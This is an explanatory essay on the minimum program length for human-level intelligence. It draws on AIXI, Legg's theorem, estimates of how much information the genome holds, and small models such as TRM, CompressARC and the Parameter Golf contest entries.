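Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to an agent that acts and receives rewards. At each step, it considers every possible environment program consistent with its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The definition fits on one line, but AIXI, like Solomonoff's method, is uncomputable.

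Hutter therefore designed AIXItl, a computable version that competes only with programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. It first goes through all possible proofs of a given length and keeps every program for which it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its own future reward. Before each action, it runs all the programs it has kept and does what the one promising the most reward suggests. There can be about 2^l of them, so an action costs on the order of

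t × 2^l steps.

AIXItl stays short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of its limits. But if l is just 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, AIXItl can take 10^301 times as long to choose each action as one of the programs would alone. The search through proofs, which happens once at the start, usually takes even longer.

Hutter concludes that if any machine outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, in the same time, apart from a very large constant factor. But the theorem behind this conclusion covers only programs with a short enough proof that they don't overestimate their own performance, and neither a brain nor a language model comes with such a proof. Hutter lists this as a limitation, though he doubts that a program beyond a certain level could find good actions without any process for justifying them.

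Commenters on *Computation complexity of AGI design* disagree about whether AIXItl matters in practice. One argued that general intelligence is easy, because the best general agent takes only a few hundred lines of C, and that abilities such as vision and humor are the hard part. Another called the optimality proof "trivial, uninteresting, and utterly useless", arguing that an agent with some built-in knowledge of the real world would easily do better on real problems.

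Hutter's own position is between these. He thinks his AIXI, the shortest known definition of a universal agent, shows that a few formulas can capture intelligence in theory, but he accepts that a practical system would probably need many special-purpose methods from the start. He also doesn't rule out the knowledge view, since he allows that evolution may have stored information in our genes that a short program would take far too long to rediscover.

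### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search is slow because it runs so many useless programs. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gets rid of the factor 2^ℓ on the running time by searching for proofs about programs. His algorithm starts from an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes at once:

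- Process A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs, looking for ones that establish that some program p always gives the same result as the specification and never takes longer than a stated time bound.
- Process B gets another 10%. It works out what each of these time bounds comes to for the input x and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the best program so far for 1 step, then starts again and runs it for 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever B finds a better one, until a program finishes.

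For any program p with a provable time bound t_p(x), the whole algorithm takes at most

5 × t_p(x) + d × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c

steps. The constants c and d depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from process C. It may run out of time just before p finishes and have to start again with twice as many steps, so its last run can have up to 2 × t_p(x) steps and all its runs together up to 4 × t_p(x). Because C gets only 80% of the time, that takes 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p(x).

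Hutter's example was the multiplication of two n-by-n matrices. If a method existed that took about n² log n steps, his algorithm would come within a factor of about five of it on large enough matrices, without anyone having discovered the method. (When Hutter wrote in 2002, nobody knew whether such a method existed.)

The catch is the constant c, which for a proof of L bits is roughly

40 × 2^(L+1) × L².

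For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, this is more than 10^300 steps, and proofs about useful programs are much longer. Process A can save its progress, so the algorithm needs to run these steps only once, but nobody could run that many even once.

Hutter's result is consistent with a theorem that the computer scientist Manuel Blum published in 1967, which is that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another is faster on all but finitely many inputs, and Blum showed how to construct problems where this speedup is as large as desired. Hutter's guarantee covers only programs that have the required proofs. If all of Blum's faster and faster programs had them, Hutter's algorithm would have to come within a factor of about five of each one, which is impossible, so beyond some point in the series the proofs must be missing.

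Hutter also shows that one program can be both nearly the shortest and nearly the fastest for a problem, again counting only programs with proofs. For the specification, he uses the shortest program that provably solves the problem, and the three processes add only a fixed amount of code. A longer program therefore can't be much faster on large enough inputs. The knowledge view could still be right, because "large enough" can mean inputs so large that 10^300 steps no longer matter. On any problem a person will ever face, a large store of knowledge could save nearly all the computation.

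### Legg's theorem

The results so far show that short programs can do a great deal if they have enough time. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved a limit on what they can do. He considers predictors, which are programs that read the beginning of a sequence of bits and guess the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. It can use any amount of time and memory, as long as it always gives an answer.

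The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor p. Ask it for its first guess and write down the opposite. Show p that bit, ask for its next guess, write down the opposite again, and continue forever.
2. Every guess that p makes about this sequence is wrong, so p never learns it.
3. A program that writes the sequence needs only a copy of p and a few lines that ask for a guess and reverse it. So the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is a small constant.
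4. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Since p can't learn this one, its complexity must be greater than n.
5. Therefore K(p) + c > n, and p itself must have a complexity of about n or more.

For example, the extremely simple sequence 101010... defeats a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. A better predictor would predict the alternation, but another sequence, hardly more complex than that predictor, would defeat it.

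Legg also shows that a complexity of about n is enough. He describes a predictor that learns every such sequence. Most of its length is one number, the count of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. The predictor runs all the programs until that many have produced enough output, ignores the rest, and follows one that fits the sequence so far. But no procedure can compute this count in general. Legg proves that once n is above roughly 1,000, a given system of mathematics can't prove that any particular predictor is this powerful. He infers that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

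Legg's theorem allows a human-level program to be very short, because people can't learn every sequence up to some high complexity. If they could, the theorem would be strong evidence for the knowledge view. For example, cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, which are short programs that turn a short secret key into a long stream of bits. As Finzi and colleagues explain, anyone with limited computation and without the key should find a good generator's output indistinguishable from coin flips. The stream's complexity is little more than the combined length of the generator and the key, yet a person could study it for a lifetime and still predict it no better than chance.

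Simple predictors can also learn some sequences at every level of complexity. A million coin flips followed by endless zeros have a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes many mistakes during the flips and none afterward. Another simple predictor can learn any repeating pattern, even a long and random one. The world may be very complex in this way, with much detail that a simple learner can pick up by observation. Legg's theorem is about learning all sequences up to a given complexity, including those in which each bit is the opposite of the learner's prediction.

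The same paper shows that the sequences that require a long predictor are extremely slow to compute. A single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit a program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, at least from some point on. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and copies the first one that matches. So a short predictor is enough for any sequence that a real computer could ever produce, but the method is hopelessly slow. After 100 bits, it has to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or

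2^202 ≈ 6 × 10^60 steps

for one guess. Legg notes that the original argument also works for measures of complexity that include time, because reversing a guess takes almost none. A fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is nearly as fast to generate.

### Counting time as well as length

This predictor has low Kolmogorov complexity even though it is hopelessly slow. Hutter gives a similar example with RSA, a common method of encryption. AIXI could learn to break RSA from very little information, because a program that tries every possible factor of the public key is only a few lines long, although it would take too long to run to be useful.

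Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, is a better measure of how hard something is to find. If a program has ℓ bits and runs for t steps, Levin search takes about

2^ℓ × t = 2^(ℓ + log₂ t)

steps to find its output, so Kt is roughly the logarithm of the search cost. Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), states that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt is the fastest way to solve any search problem, within a constant factor. On this scale, evolution's budget is 136 bits. A human-level system that takes 10^24 steps to produce uses up 80 of them on running time.

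*Computation complexity of AGI design* conjectures that Kt is very high for any program with human-level general intelligence, so designing one from scratch may be infeasible. The argument rests mostly on an analogy with problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. One commenter objected that Kt counts only the logarithm of running time, which makes time almost irrelevant. A search that takes 2^100 years adds only about 160 bits, while describing the problem can take several kilobytes. The commenter would rather add the running time itself to the program's length.

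Kt counts the logarithm of the running time, which is right for a blind search, because one more bit of program length and a doubling of the running time each double the work. The logarithm is misleading for running or training a system. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 steps adds only about 10 bits to Kt, but the training run then needs a thousand times as much computation.

The physicist Charles Bennett's logical depth keeps the two quantities separate. It measures how long it takes to produce an object from a program that is nearly as short as possible:

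depth_s(x) = min{time(p) : U(p) = x and ℓ(p) ≤ K(x) + s},

where s is the number of extra bits allowed. A million repetitions of "01" have little depth, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips have little depth too, since their shortest program is basically a copy of them. AlphaZero's trained network is probably deep, because nobody knows a short program that produces it without something like the whole training run.

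The disagreement about human-level intelligence can be stated more clearly in these terms. Supporters of the knowledge view think a human-level system has no short description unless the description can refer to a large body of existing knowledge. Some supporters of the computation view could accept a short description but would expect great depth. Byrnes forecasts that a short learning program can produce such a system from its experience at little depth, perhaps 10^21 to 10^22 steps. Nobody can calculate the depth of a mind, because that would require knowing its Kolmogorov complexity first, but a working program would give upper limits on length and time.

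Finzi and colleagues propose a more practical measure, epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. They estimate it from training runs. The simplest way is to add up how far the model's error is above its final level over the course of training. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, epiplexity can increase when a simple program does more computation. Their example is the Game of Life, in which a few fixed rules turn cells on a grid on and off. Someone with unlimited computation could predict the grid by applying the rules step by step. A learner without enough time for that has to know what objects form on the grid, how they move and what happens when they collide, and this knowledge can take much more space to write down than the rules. So even if the world ran on a short program, the program for a mind that had to predict it quickly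 might still need to be long.

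## How much information the human genome supplies

Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest human-level program, but DNA sets an upper limit on it. A fertilized human egg grows into someone who can learn physics, and a chimpanzee egg doesn't. Most of the inherited difference must be in the genome, so the program for a human-level learner doesn't need to be longer than the genome plus whatever it takes to read it. Byrnes relies on this argument when he says the design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome.

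### From 775 megabytes to perhaps 8

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the total is

3.1×10^9 × 2 = 6.2×10^9 bits, or about 775 megabytes.

That is roughly what an old compact disc holds, as *Lost in translation* points out. (Most cells contain two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are so similar that the second adds very little.)

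Much of this DNA has no effect on survival. Geneticists estimate how much of it matters by comparing species. Most mutations at a position that matters are harmful, and natural selection removes them, so the position changes more slowly than chance would predict. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports a comparison of 240 mammal species that found at least 332 million such positions, which hold 83 megabytes. An earlier estimate, in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, was 253 million positions, or 63 megabytes.

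Comparing distant species can miss DNA that became useful only recently. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses variation among living people to infer that 7.7 to 9.2% of mutations in noncoding DNA, the part that doesn't code for proteins, are harmful. Adding the protein-coding part, at two bits per letter, gives roughly 65 to 77 megabytes. Most of the harmful noncoding mutations have such small effects that selection only weakly favors one letter over another, so many positions probably carry less than two bits.

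Biochemical activity is a poor guide to how much of the genome is useful, though some people use the much higher figure of about 80%, which is the share that shows such activity. According to Ponting, 88% of 15.6 million places where regulatory proteins attach to DNA showed no sign of selection across mammals.

Compression would shrink the whole genome more than the useful part. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) found in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* that repeats make up more than half of the DNA in ape chromosomes, excluding the sex chromosomes. But most repeats probably aren't under selection, so the 83 megabytes already leave them out.

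Any estimate of how much of the selected DNA affects the brain is mostly guesswork. Neurons need much of the same machinery as other cells, and one gene can affect both the brain and the liver. If a tenth of the selected DNA matters for intelligence, that is about 8 megabytes, close to Baum's estimate of 10, but a third would be just as easy to defend.

### Why the wiring diagram doesn't fit

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates how much information it would take to list the brain's 10^14 or so synapses. Picking out one target among 10^11 neurons takes log₂ 10^11 ≈ 37 bits, so the whole list takes

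37 × 10^14 = 3.7×10^15 bits,

about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold, even without recording how strong each connection is.

| | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| List of the brain's connections | 460,000 |
| GPT-3's parameters | 200 |
| Whole human genome | 0.775 |
| DNA under selection | 0.083 |
| A tenth of that | 0.008 |

The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome large enough to hold its full wiring diagram. A table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which takes only about 90,000 bits, and the genome holds 200 million. The human genome has to supply wiring rules instead. A rule can be as simple as "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which would wire a grid of any size. Another of Zador's examples, to find the network that plays Go as well as possible given the rules of the game, is also very short but takes a great deal of computation to carry out.

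These numbers are a serious problem for the view that people are born with a large store of facts. Cyc's 30 million rules, at ten words each, would take up nearly 2 gigabytes as text. Even compressed to a fifth of that, they would be more than four times the size of the 83 megabytes of DNA under selection. Baum's version of the knowledge view avoids this problem because he expects the inherited program to be compact. Still, an 83-megabyte program printed as text would fill about 33,000 pages, far more than the code for training GPT-3.

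Finding a short description can also take a lot of computation. Cotra's forecast included a "genome anchor", in which a human-level system has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Epoch AI gives the anchor's median estimate of training compute as 10^33 FLOP.

### What the genome leaves out

DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. The cell adds less to the program than it might seem to, because the instructions for the egg's proteins are in the mother's genome, which is almost identical to the child's. Much of the remaining process, such as protein folding, follows from physics. A programmer would have to write a substitute for whatever part of that chemistry the brain's learning depends on. In theory this adds only a constant to the program's length, as translating between two programming languages does, but it's hard to say how large the constant is for translating chemistry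 into code.

A child also needs an environment to learn from. The post *evolution could encode the brain in dna*, on the forum LessWrong, compares this environment to an enormous library of ready-made code that DNA can call on. If parents reliably show their children pictures of bears, the genome only has to make children pay attention to what their parents show them, and doesn't have to describe a bear. DNA could then build further circuits out of learned ones, for example by copying a structure from one brain region to another. So a very specific design might fit into very few bits, provided the environment is reliable.

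An AI can use much of the same library, since its developers can give it text, images and video. This data counts separately from the learning program, as GPT-3's training text does, but the program stays short.

The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger objects on different grounds, arguing that the brain's wiring emerges from a long growth process in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so there may be no way to predict the wiring from the genome without going through that process. Even tiny programs can behave this way. A commenter on the LessWrong post cites a machine with five internal states and two symbols that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. *The Genomic Code* (2024) similarly describes the genome as a compressed model of the organism, which evolution encoded over many generations and each individual decodes by developing.

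This means the program may have great logical depth, Bennett's measure of how long a short description takes to unfold, without being any longer. Engineers could skip most of the growth if a learner can start from random connections, as Byrnes thinks the cortex does. But if the details of growth matter, engineers would have to simulate something like a whole childhood, and perhaps prenatal development too, to find out whether a change to the code improved it.

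Experience supplies far more information than DNA does. Byrnes estimates that an adult knows 10^11 to 10^12 bits, about 150 to 1,500 times what the DNA under selection can hold. Another LessWrong commenter says at least 99.999% of the information in the brain comes from the environment or builds up during development. But that figure includes accidents of growth, which take many bits to describe and may be useless. The genome therefore limits only the length of the learning program.

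### Growing a large network from a small one

The learner may not be general, either. Zador argues that most animal behavior is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt, colts walk within hours, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In his view, animals learn quickly mainly because they are born with highly structured brains, not because they use an undiscovered learning algorithm. He calls the compression of all this structure into so little DNA the "genomic bottleneck".

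Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small "genome" can produce a large network that works from the start. Zador was part of the team. Their method has four steps:

1. Give every neuron in the large network a label made of binary digits.
2. Train the large network briefly on its task.
3. Train a small network to take the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them.
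4. Replace all the large network's connections with the small network's outputs, and go back to step 2.

For recognizing handwritten digits, they repeated this 500 times, then generated a new large network and tested it before training it.

| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
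| Small photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections scores about 10% on either task. In the first row, 1,973 numbers generate a network of 636,010 numbers. The team also compressed a network that plays the video game BeamRider about 3,500-fold with little loss.

In a simulation of a running cheetah, ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as sliding upside down. Networks grown from a genome only 4.9 times smaller than the network itself ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. The genome was apparently too small to encode tricks that work only in one setting.

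The compressed networks started with a higher score on the photographs, but then improved only at the same rate as an ordinary network with that score. A network grown for handwritten digits learned to recognize clothes slightly more slowly than a random one. But transfer from the photographs to pictures of house numbers worked well, and the small genome was as useful for this as the full set of connections.

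These experiments show that a little code can hold a skill, but they don't show that it can hold a powerful general learning method, so they support the knowledge view more than the short-program view. Shuvaev and colleagues also had to train the large network in order to find the small one, and they copied what it had learned back into the genome, which animals can't do. Their compression is far below the brain's 600,000-fold, but it might improve with larger networks, since the smallest usable genome in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

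Later versions have tried other ways of generating the connections. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a method that stores a range of likely values for each connection and draws one at random does better at high compression. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) uses a small network to generate the connections between modules of a larger network with memory. The resulting network was easier to compress and more robust to disturbance than one trained directly, but the tasks were simple, such as working out whether a count is odd or even.

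### What separates human from chimpanzee DNA

Yudkowsky's argument from apes to humans depends on the change between them being small. The popular figure of a 1% difference goes back to early comparisons of protein-coding DNA, as *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes* explains. A 2006 review, *What makes us human*, puts the difference at 35 million single letters, or 1.23%, plus about 90 million letters of insertions and deletions. Using more complete genomes, *MUMmer4* found a 1.93% difference in the DNA that could be matched up.

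Yoo and colleagues have since published essentially complete genomes of six ape species. In their comparisons, 12.5 to 27.3% of an ape genome doesn't line up one-to-one with another's. The lower figures cover only the parts that do line up, so the two are consistent. Much of the DNA that doesn't line up is repetitive DNA that changes quickly or is hard to align, although some of it contains duplicated genes.

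If half of the 35 million single-letter differences arose on the human side, that makes about 17 million changes. Had they fallen at random, about a tenth, or fewer than 2 million, would be at positions under selection. The real number should be lower, because selection removes most changes at those positions. Listing 2 million changes and their positions would take about 2.6 megabytes, not counting insertions and duplications.

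Researchers have specific candidates for the changes that mattered. Yoo and colleagues identify 3,268 regions that changed unusually fast on the human branch, more than twice as many as were found in earlier, incomplete genomes. The method detects fast change whatever its cause, so some of these regions may just mutate a lot. The new genomes also confirm several genes that only humans have, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*, which researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex.

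So the edit from ape to human could well have been short, even if the program it changed was long. Zador thinks other mammals already had the long part, since he sees no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If he's right, an engineer who could build a mouse's brain would have done most of the work of building a human one, but the shortness of the edit doesn't make the mouse's brain any easier to build.

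### How fast selection can add information

We might learn more about the size of the edit from limits on the speed of evolution. In a simple model from the physicist David MacKay's 2003 textbook on information theory, organisms reproduce asexually and only the better half of each generation survives. Selection then adds at most about one bit per generation, because each organism is either in the better half or not.

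Yoo and colleagues date the split between humans and chimpanzees to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. At 25 years per generation, that is about 240,000 generations. A limit of one bit per generation would mean that selection added at most 240,000 bits on the way to humans, or 30 kilobytes, which is about a dozen pages of text.

Unfortunately for this argument, people reproduce sexually. Sex brings together good variants from different parents, so selection can work on many positions at once. In MacKay's model, the gain can then reach about √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. Using only the DNA under selection,

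√(6.6×10^8) ≈ 26,000 bits per generation.

Over 240,000 generations, that comes to about 6×10^9 bits, nine times as much as this DNA can hold, so the limit no longer rules out any amount of information that would fit in it.

Real populations surely gain information more slowly than in MacKay's model, which assumes that every position contributes independently and that the fitter half always survives. Di and colleagues find that most harmful noncoding mutations reduce fitness by less than 0.1%, and selection this weak acts slowly. By a standard approximation, a variant with an advantage s spreads through a population of N people in about (2/s) ln(2N) generations. With s = 0.001 and N = 10,000, that is about 20,000 generations, or half a million years. But many variants can spread at the same time, so slow progress at each position doesn't imply a small total gain.

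### Could engineers read the program?

Even if the part of the genome that matters is only 8 megabytes long, engineers could copy it only if they understood it. *A Dialogue on AGI* defines the "legibility hypothesis" as the claim that people could work out the genome's algorithm for general intelligence. Gottfried, one of its two imaginary speakers, gives this a 95% chance, noting that a single programmer wrote the Python interpreter, a complex program of about a megabyte. The other, Edmund, gives it 1%, arguing that evolution did not favor designs that people would find easy to understand.

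Edmund has the stronger argument about Python, since writing a program is much easier than deciphering one that nobody wrote. But he also compares the genome to a program picked at random from all programs of the same complexity, which is too pessimistic because evolution reuses parts, such as the repeating units of the cortex.

Baum compared the genome to source code. *The Genomic Code* compares it to a neural network in which genes are the nodes, their effects on one another are the connections, and evolution sets the strengths of those connections. If that's the better comparison, reading the genome may be more like reading GPT-3's parameters than reading the code that trained it.

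Biologists have made limited progress in reading the genome. The comparison of 240 mammals located 101 million of the selected positions exactly, but Ponting notes that about half of these are outside protein-coding DNA and have no known function. AI systems may be able to read the genome better than people do, which would help engineers even if the legibility hypothesis is false.

Engineers can also study the brain directly and take only the ideas they need. Zador's example is the convolutional network, an image-recognition design that applies the same small pattern detector to every part of a picture. Its inventors took the idea partly from the visual cortex. The design needs only a few lines of code and was in use more than a decade before anyone had sequenced the human genome.

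## What very small programs and models have achieved

Working AI systems set upper limits on program length too, and people have made both the training code and the trained models very small.

### A language model in 200 lines

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has spent about a decade rewriting neural-network software to make it as short as possible. His shortest version trains and runs a GPT-style model in 200 lines of Python with no extra libraries. He writes in *microgpt* that anything beyond this code only adds efficiency.

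The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026) describes a model with 4,192 parameters that learns from 32,000 names, one letter at a time. It chooses among 27 symbols (26 letters and a marker for where a name begins or ends), so its average error before training is ln 27 ≈ 3.3. After 1,000 training steps, the error is about 2.37, equivalent to choosing among e^2.37 ≈ 11 equally likely symbols, and the model can invent plausible names. Even with the Python interpreter, which adds roughly a megabyte, the program is much shorter than the 8 megabytes of DNA that might matter for intelligence.

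If plain Python manages ten million operations a second, repeating GPT-3's training in it would take about a billion years. Practical training programs get their speed from software that other people wrote. *llm.c* (Willison, 2024) describes a Karpathy project that trains GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in just over 1,000 lines of C, but those lines rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for its graphics chips.

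Karpathy's nanochat covers every step of building a small chatbot in about 8,000 lines of code, on top of the PyTorch library. Willison reports that training for four hours on eight rented H100 chips, for about $100, produces a model with 561 million parameters that can hold an almost coherent conversation. Training for 12 hours produces a model that slightly outperforms GPT-2. At 40 characters a line, the code is about 320 kilobytes. The main training text is 24 gigabytes, about 75,000 times as large.

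So the code for training a chatbot is short, which is consistent with all three views. For the short-program view to be correct, there must also be some equally short code that achieves much more with much less text or computation.

### Seven million parameters on the ARC puzzles

The ARC puzzles look like a good place to find such code. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. François Chollet designed the puzzles to test how well a system picks up a new skill from very few examples.

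Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, presents the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, which has 7 million parameters in two layers. The network keeps a proposed answer and a separate scratchpad. It revises the scratchpad six times, then the answer once, and goes through this cycle three times per round for up to 16 rounds. The same two layers therefore run up to

(6 + 1) × 3 × 16 = 336 times

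on one puzzle, which makes the model short at the price of more computation. On very hard Sudokus, a 5-million-parameter version trained on 1,000 puzzles solved 87.4% of 423,000 new ones. Doubling the number of layers and halving the scratchpad revisions lowered the score to 79.5%, apparently because the larger network memorized its few training puzzles. Baum's argument about compact programs would predict that. (An ordinary program that fits on a page can solve every Sudoku by trial and backtracking, so the interest is in the learning, not the Sudokus.)

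TRM scored 44.6% on the first set of ARC puzzles and 7.8% on the harder second set, ahead of several large language models of the time. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda's *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) raised these scores to 50.0% and 8.3% with a simpler design. It also cites a model with twice as many layers and a training schedule twice as long, which scored 53.8% and 16.0%. Large models have improved faster. Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on the second set as of December 2025.

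The tiny models also get more help than "7 million parameters" suggests. ARC Prize (2025), the organization that runs the contest, notes that all the material task-specific training happens at test time. In other words, the network trains on the worked examples of the very puzzles it will be scored on, though without their answers. Each puzzle has its own identifying list of 512 numbers, which the network adjusts during training, and so does each of up to 1,000 recolored, rotated or shifted copies. For the 960 puzzles in the first set and a related collection, that could come to

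960 × 1,000 × 512 ≈ 490 million numbers,

or 70 times as many as the network itself contains.

These lists are essential to TRM. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a published version that scored 40%. When they replaced each puzzle's list with a blank or random one, the score fell to zero. They suggest that the list may act as a key to a stored "program" for that puzzle, which the small network then runs. If so, the model can't attempt a new puzzle until somebody has trained it on that puzzle's examples.

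Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that the 40% depended on a vote among answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. With a single attempt at the original, the model scored 29.25%. The repeated revisions added little at this stage, raising the score from 38.25% after the first cycle to 40.5% after the last. They matter more on Sudoku, where Glass and colleagues raised their model's score from 91.2% to 96.7% just by running it for 64 rounds instead of 16.

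Training also took a fair amount of computation. TRM trained for about three days on four H100s, which at full speed would perform about 10^21 FLOP in that time. Byrnes forecasts that human-level AI will need only 2.5 times as much.

### Learning from a single puzzle

CompressARC, the subject of Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, is smaller still, at 76,000 parameters, and starts each puzzle with random ones. It has no other puzzles to learn from. It looks for a short description of the whole puzzle, including the missing grid, on the theory that the shortest description will fill that grid in the most sensible way. Solomonoff induction does the same with unlimited computation. Searching through actual programs would take far too long, so CompressARC adjusts a neural network to reduce

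L = (bits to specify the network's input) + (bits to correct its output).

The network can put anything in the missing grid, because only errors on the known grids count. After 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes per puzzle, the network solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first set. ARC Prize puts its score on the second set at about 4%.

A score of 20% is remarkable for a system trained only on the puzzle it is solving. A standard image network trained under the same restriction solved 0.75%. But the formula treats the length of the network's parameters as a constant. At two bytes each, the parameters take up about 150 kilobytes, while even a puzzle with eight full-sized grids takes up only about 3 kilobytes. So CompressARC doesn't really find a short program for any one puzzle.

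CompressARC also relies heavily on what Liao and Gu built in. Swapping a puzzle's colors or rotating its grids doesn't change how their network treats it, and the network has special operations for moving things by one pixel or extending them along a line. They used the training puzzles to help choose these features. Their table lists a brute-force search over hand-written rules at 40%, on a different, private set of puzzles. CompressARC is good evidence that a learner needs very little data if it has the right assumptions, which in this case Liao and Gu supplied.

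### Predicting text in 16 megabytes

In March 2026 OpenAI started Parameter Golf, a contest to build the best predictor of web text that fits, together with its training code, into 16 megabytes. Training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100s, which is about 5×10^18 FLOP at full speed, or roughly 200,000 times less than the lifetime anchor. The score was the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of new text. Lower scores were better, and blind guessing would score 8.

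The starting model scored 1.2244. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the best verified score fell to 1.058 over 43 days and about 2,000 submissions. CodeSOTA's *parameter golf* lists a slightly better score of 1.0565. Contestants lowered the best score by about 0.10 in the first five days, 0.06 in the next month and 0.006 in the last week.

Some of the early progress came from changing how the models were scored. The starting code cut the text into separate blocks, so the model had to predict the first words of each block with almost no context. Overlapping the blocks improved the score by 0.032 without any change to the model. Some contestants stored each parameter in six bits instead of eight, which leaves room for about 21 million parameters. Others ran the same layers several times, as TRM does, or kept training the model on test text it had already been scored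 on. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9 because they suspected that test data had leaked into them.

Among the strongest entries, the only technique that still clearly helped was blending in simple counts of which words tend to follow which, an old method. Individual techniques rarely improved the score by more than 1%. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the vast majority of contestants used AI coding agents, so many people could easily try unusual ideas, yet nobody found one that helped a lot. This is only slight evidence against a shortcut that is easy to find, because a method that learns slowly at first and then overtakes the others would lose a ten-minute contest.

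The older Hutter Prize, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, counts all the data a program needs, including training data, which Parameter Golf leaves out. Contestants must reproduce the first gigabyte of Wikipedia exactly, and their score is the size of the compressed file plus the program that unpacks it. That total is an upper bound on the text's Kolmogorov complexity. Programs may use at most 10 gigabytes of memory and run for about 50 hours.

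| | Record size in bytes | Bits per byte of text |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019, before the prize for this file | 116,673,681 | 0.93 |
| May 2021 | 115,352,938 | 0.92 |
| July 2023 | 114,156,155 | 0.91 |
| September 2024 | 110,793,128 | 0.89 |

The record fell by only 5% in five years. These figures aren't comparable with Parameter Golf's, since Wikipedia is different text with a lot of repetitive formatting. *nncp*, a program that exceeds the prize's limits, compresses the text to about 107 megabytes, so extra computation doesn't shrink the result much either. A more recent entry, *cmix-obias*, runs an earlier program's methods 76% faster and uses the time saved to run a larger neural network.

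These compressors learn as they go, using the text they have already seen to predict what comes next, and the program that does the learning is tiny. In the 2017 winning entry to an earlier contest, which used a tenth as much text, the unpacking program took up 42 kilobytes out of 15.3 megabytes, and the rest encoded what the program couldn't predict. Contestants can tune their programs to the file, but any tuning adds to the total size. Hutter hopes that the ultimate compressor would have to understand what it compresses. So far the winners predict the next character extremely well but can't answer questions.

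### A cognitive core

Karpathy thinks language models could be much smaller if they memorized less. A person can't recite a string of random digits after seeing it once, but a language model can sometimes reproduce one after one or two rounds of training on it. He suspects that this memorization hinders models, and that bad memory forces people to look for general patterns. He also thinks that most web text is junk and that a large part of a big model's parameters goes into storing it.

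Karpathy proposes a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the methods of thinking and looks up the facts. In his original wording, quoted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, it would have a few billion parameters. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that a billion could be enough for a very good one in 20 years. Patel thought it might be far smaller, given how quickly models had already shrunk. Karpathy doubted it, because he thought a model that has to look everything up can't reason anything through internally.

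Researchers have measured how much information models can store per parameter. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly how many bits of fact the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per parameter using random strings, which models can only memorize.

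A billion parameters at 2 bits each hold 2×10^9 bits, or 250 megabytes. Byrnes estimates that an adult knows 10^11 to 10^12 bits, at least 50 times as much. A billion-parameter core would therefore lack nearly everything a person knows. Someone with the knowledge view would expect it to fail, since a reader who knows no physics gets little from looking up a physics paper. Lenat similarly argued that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows.

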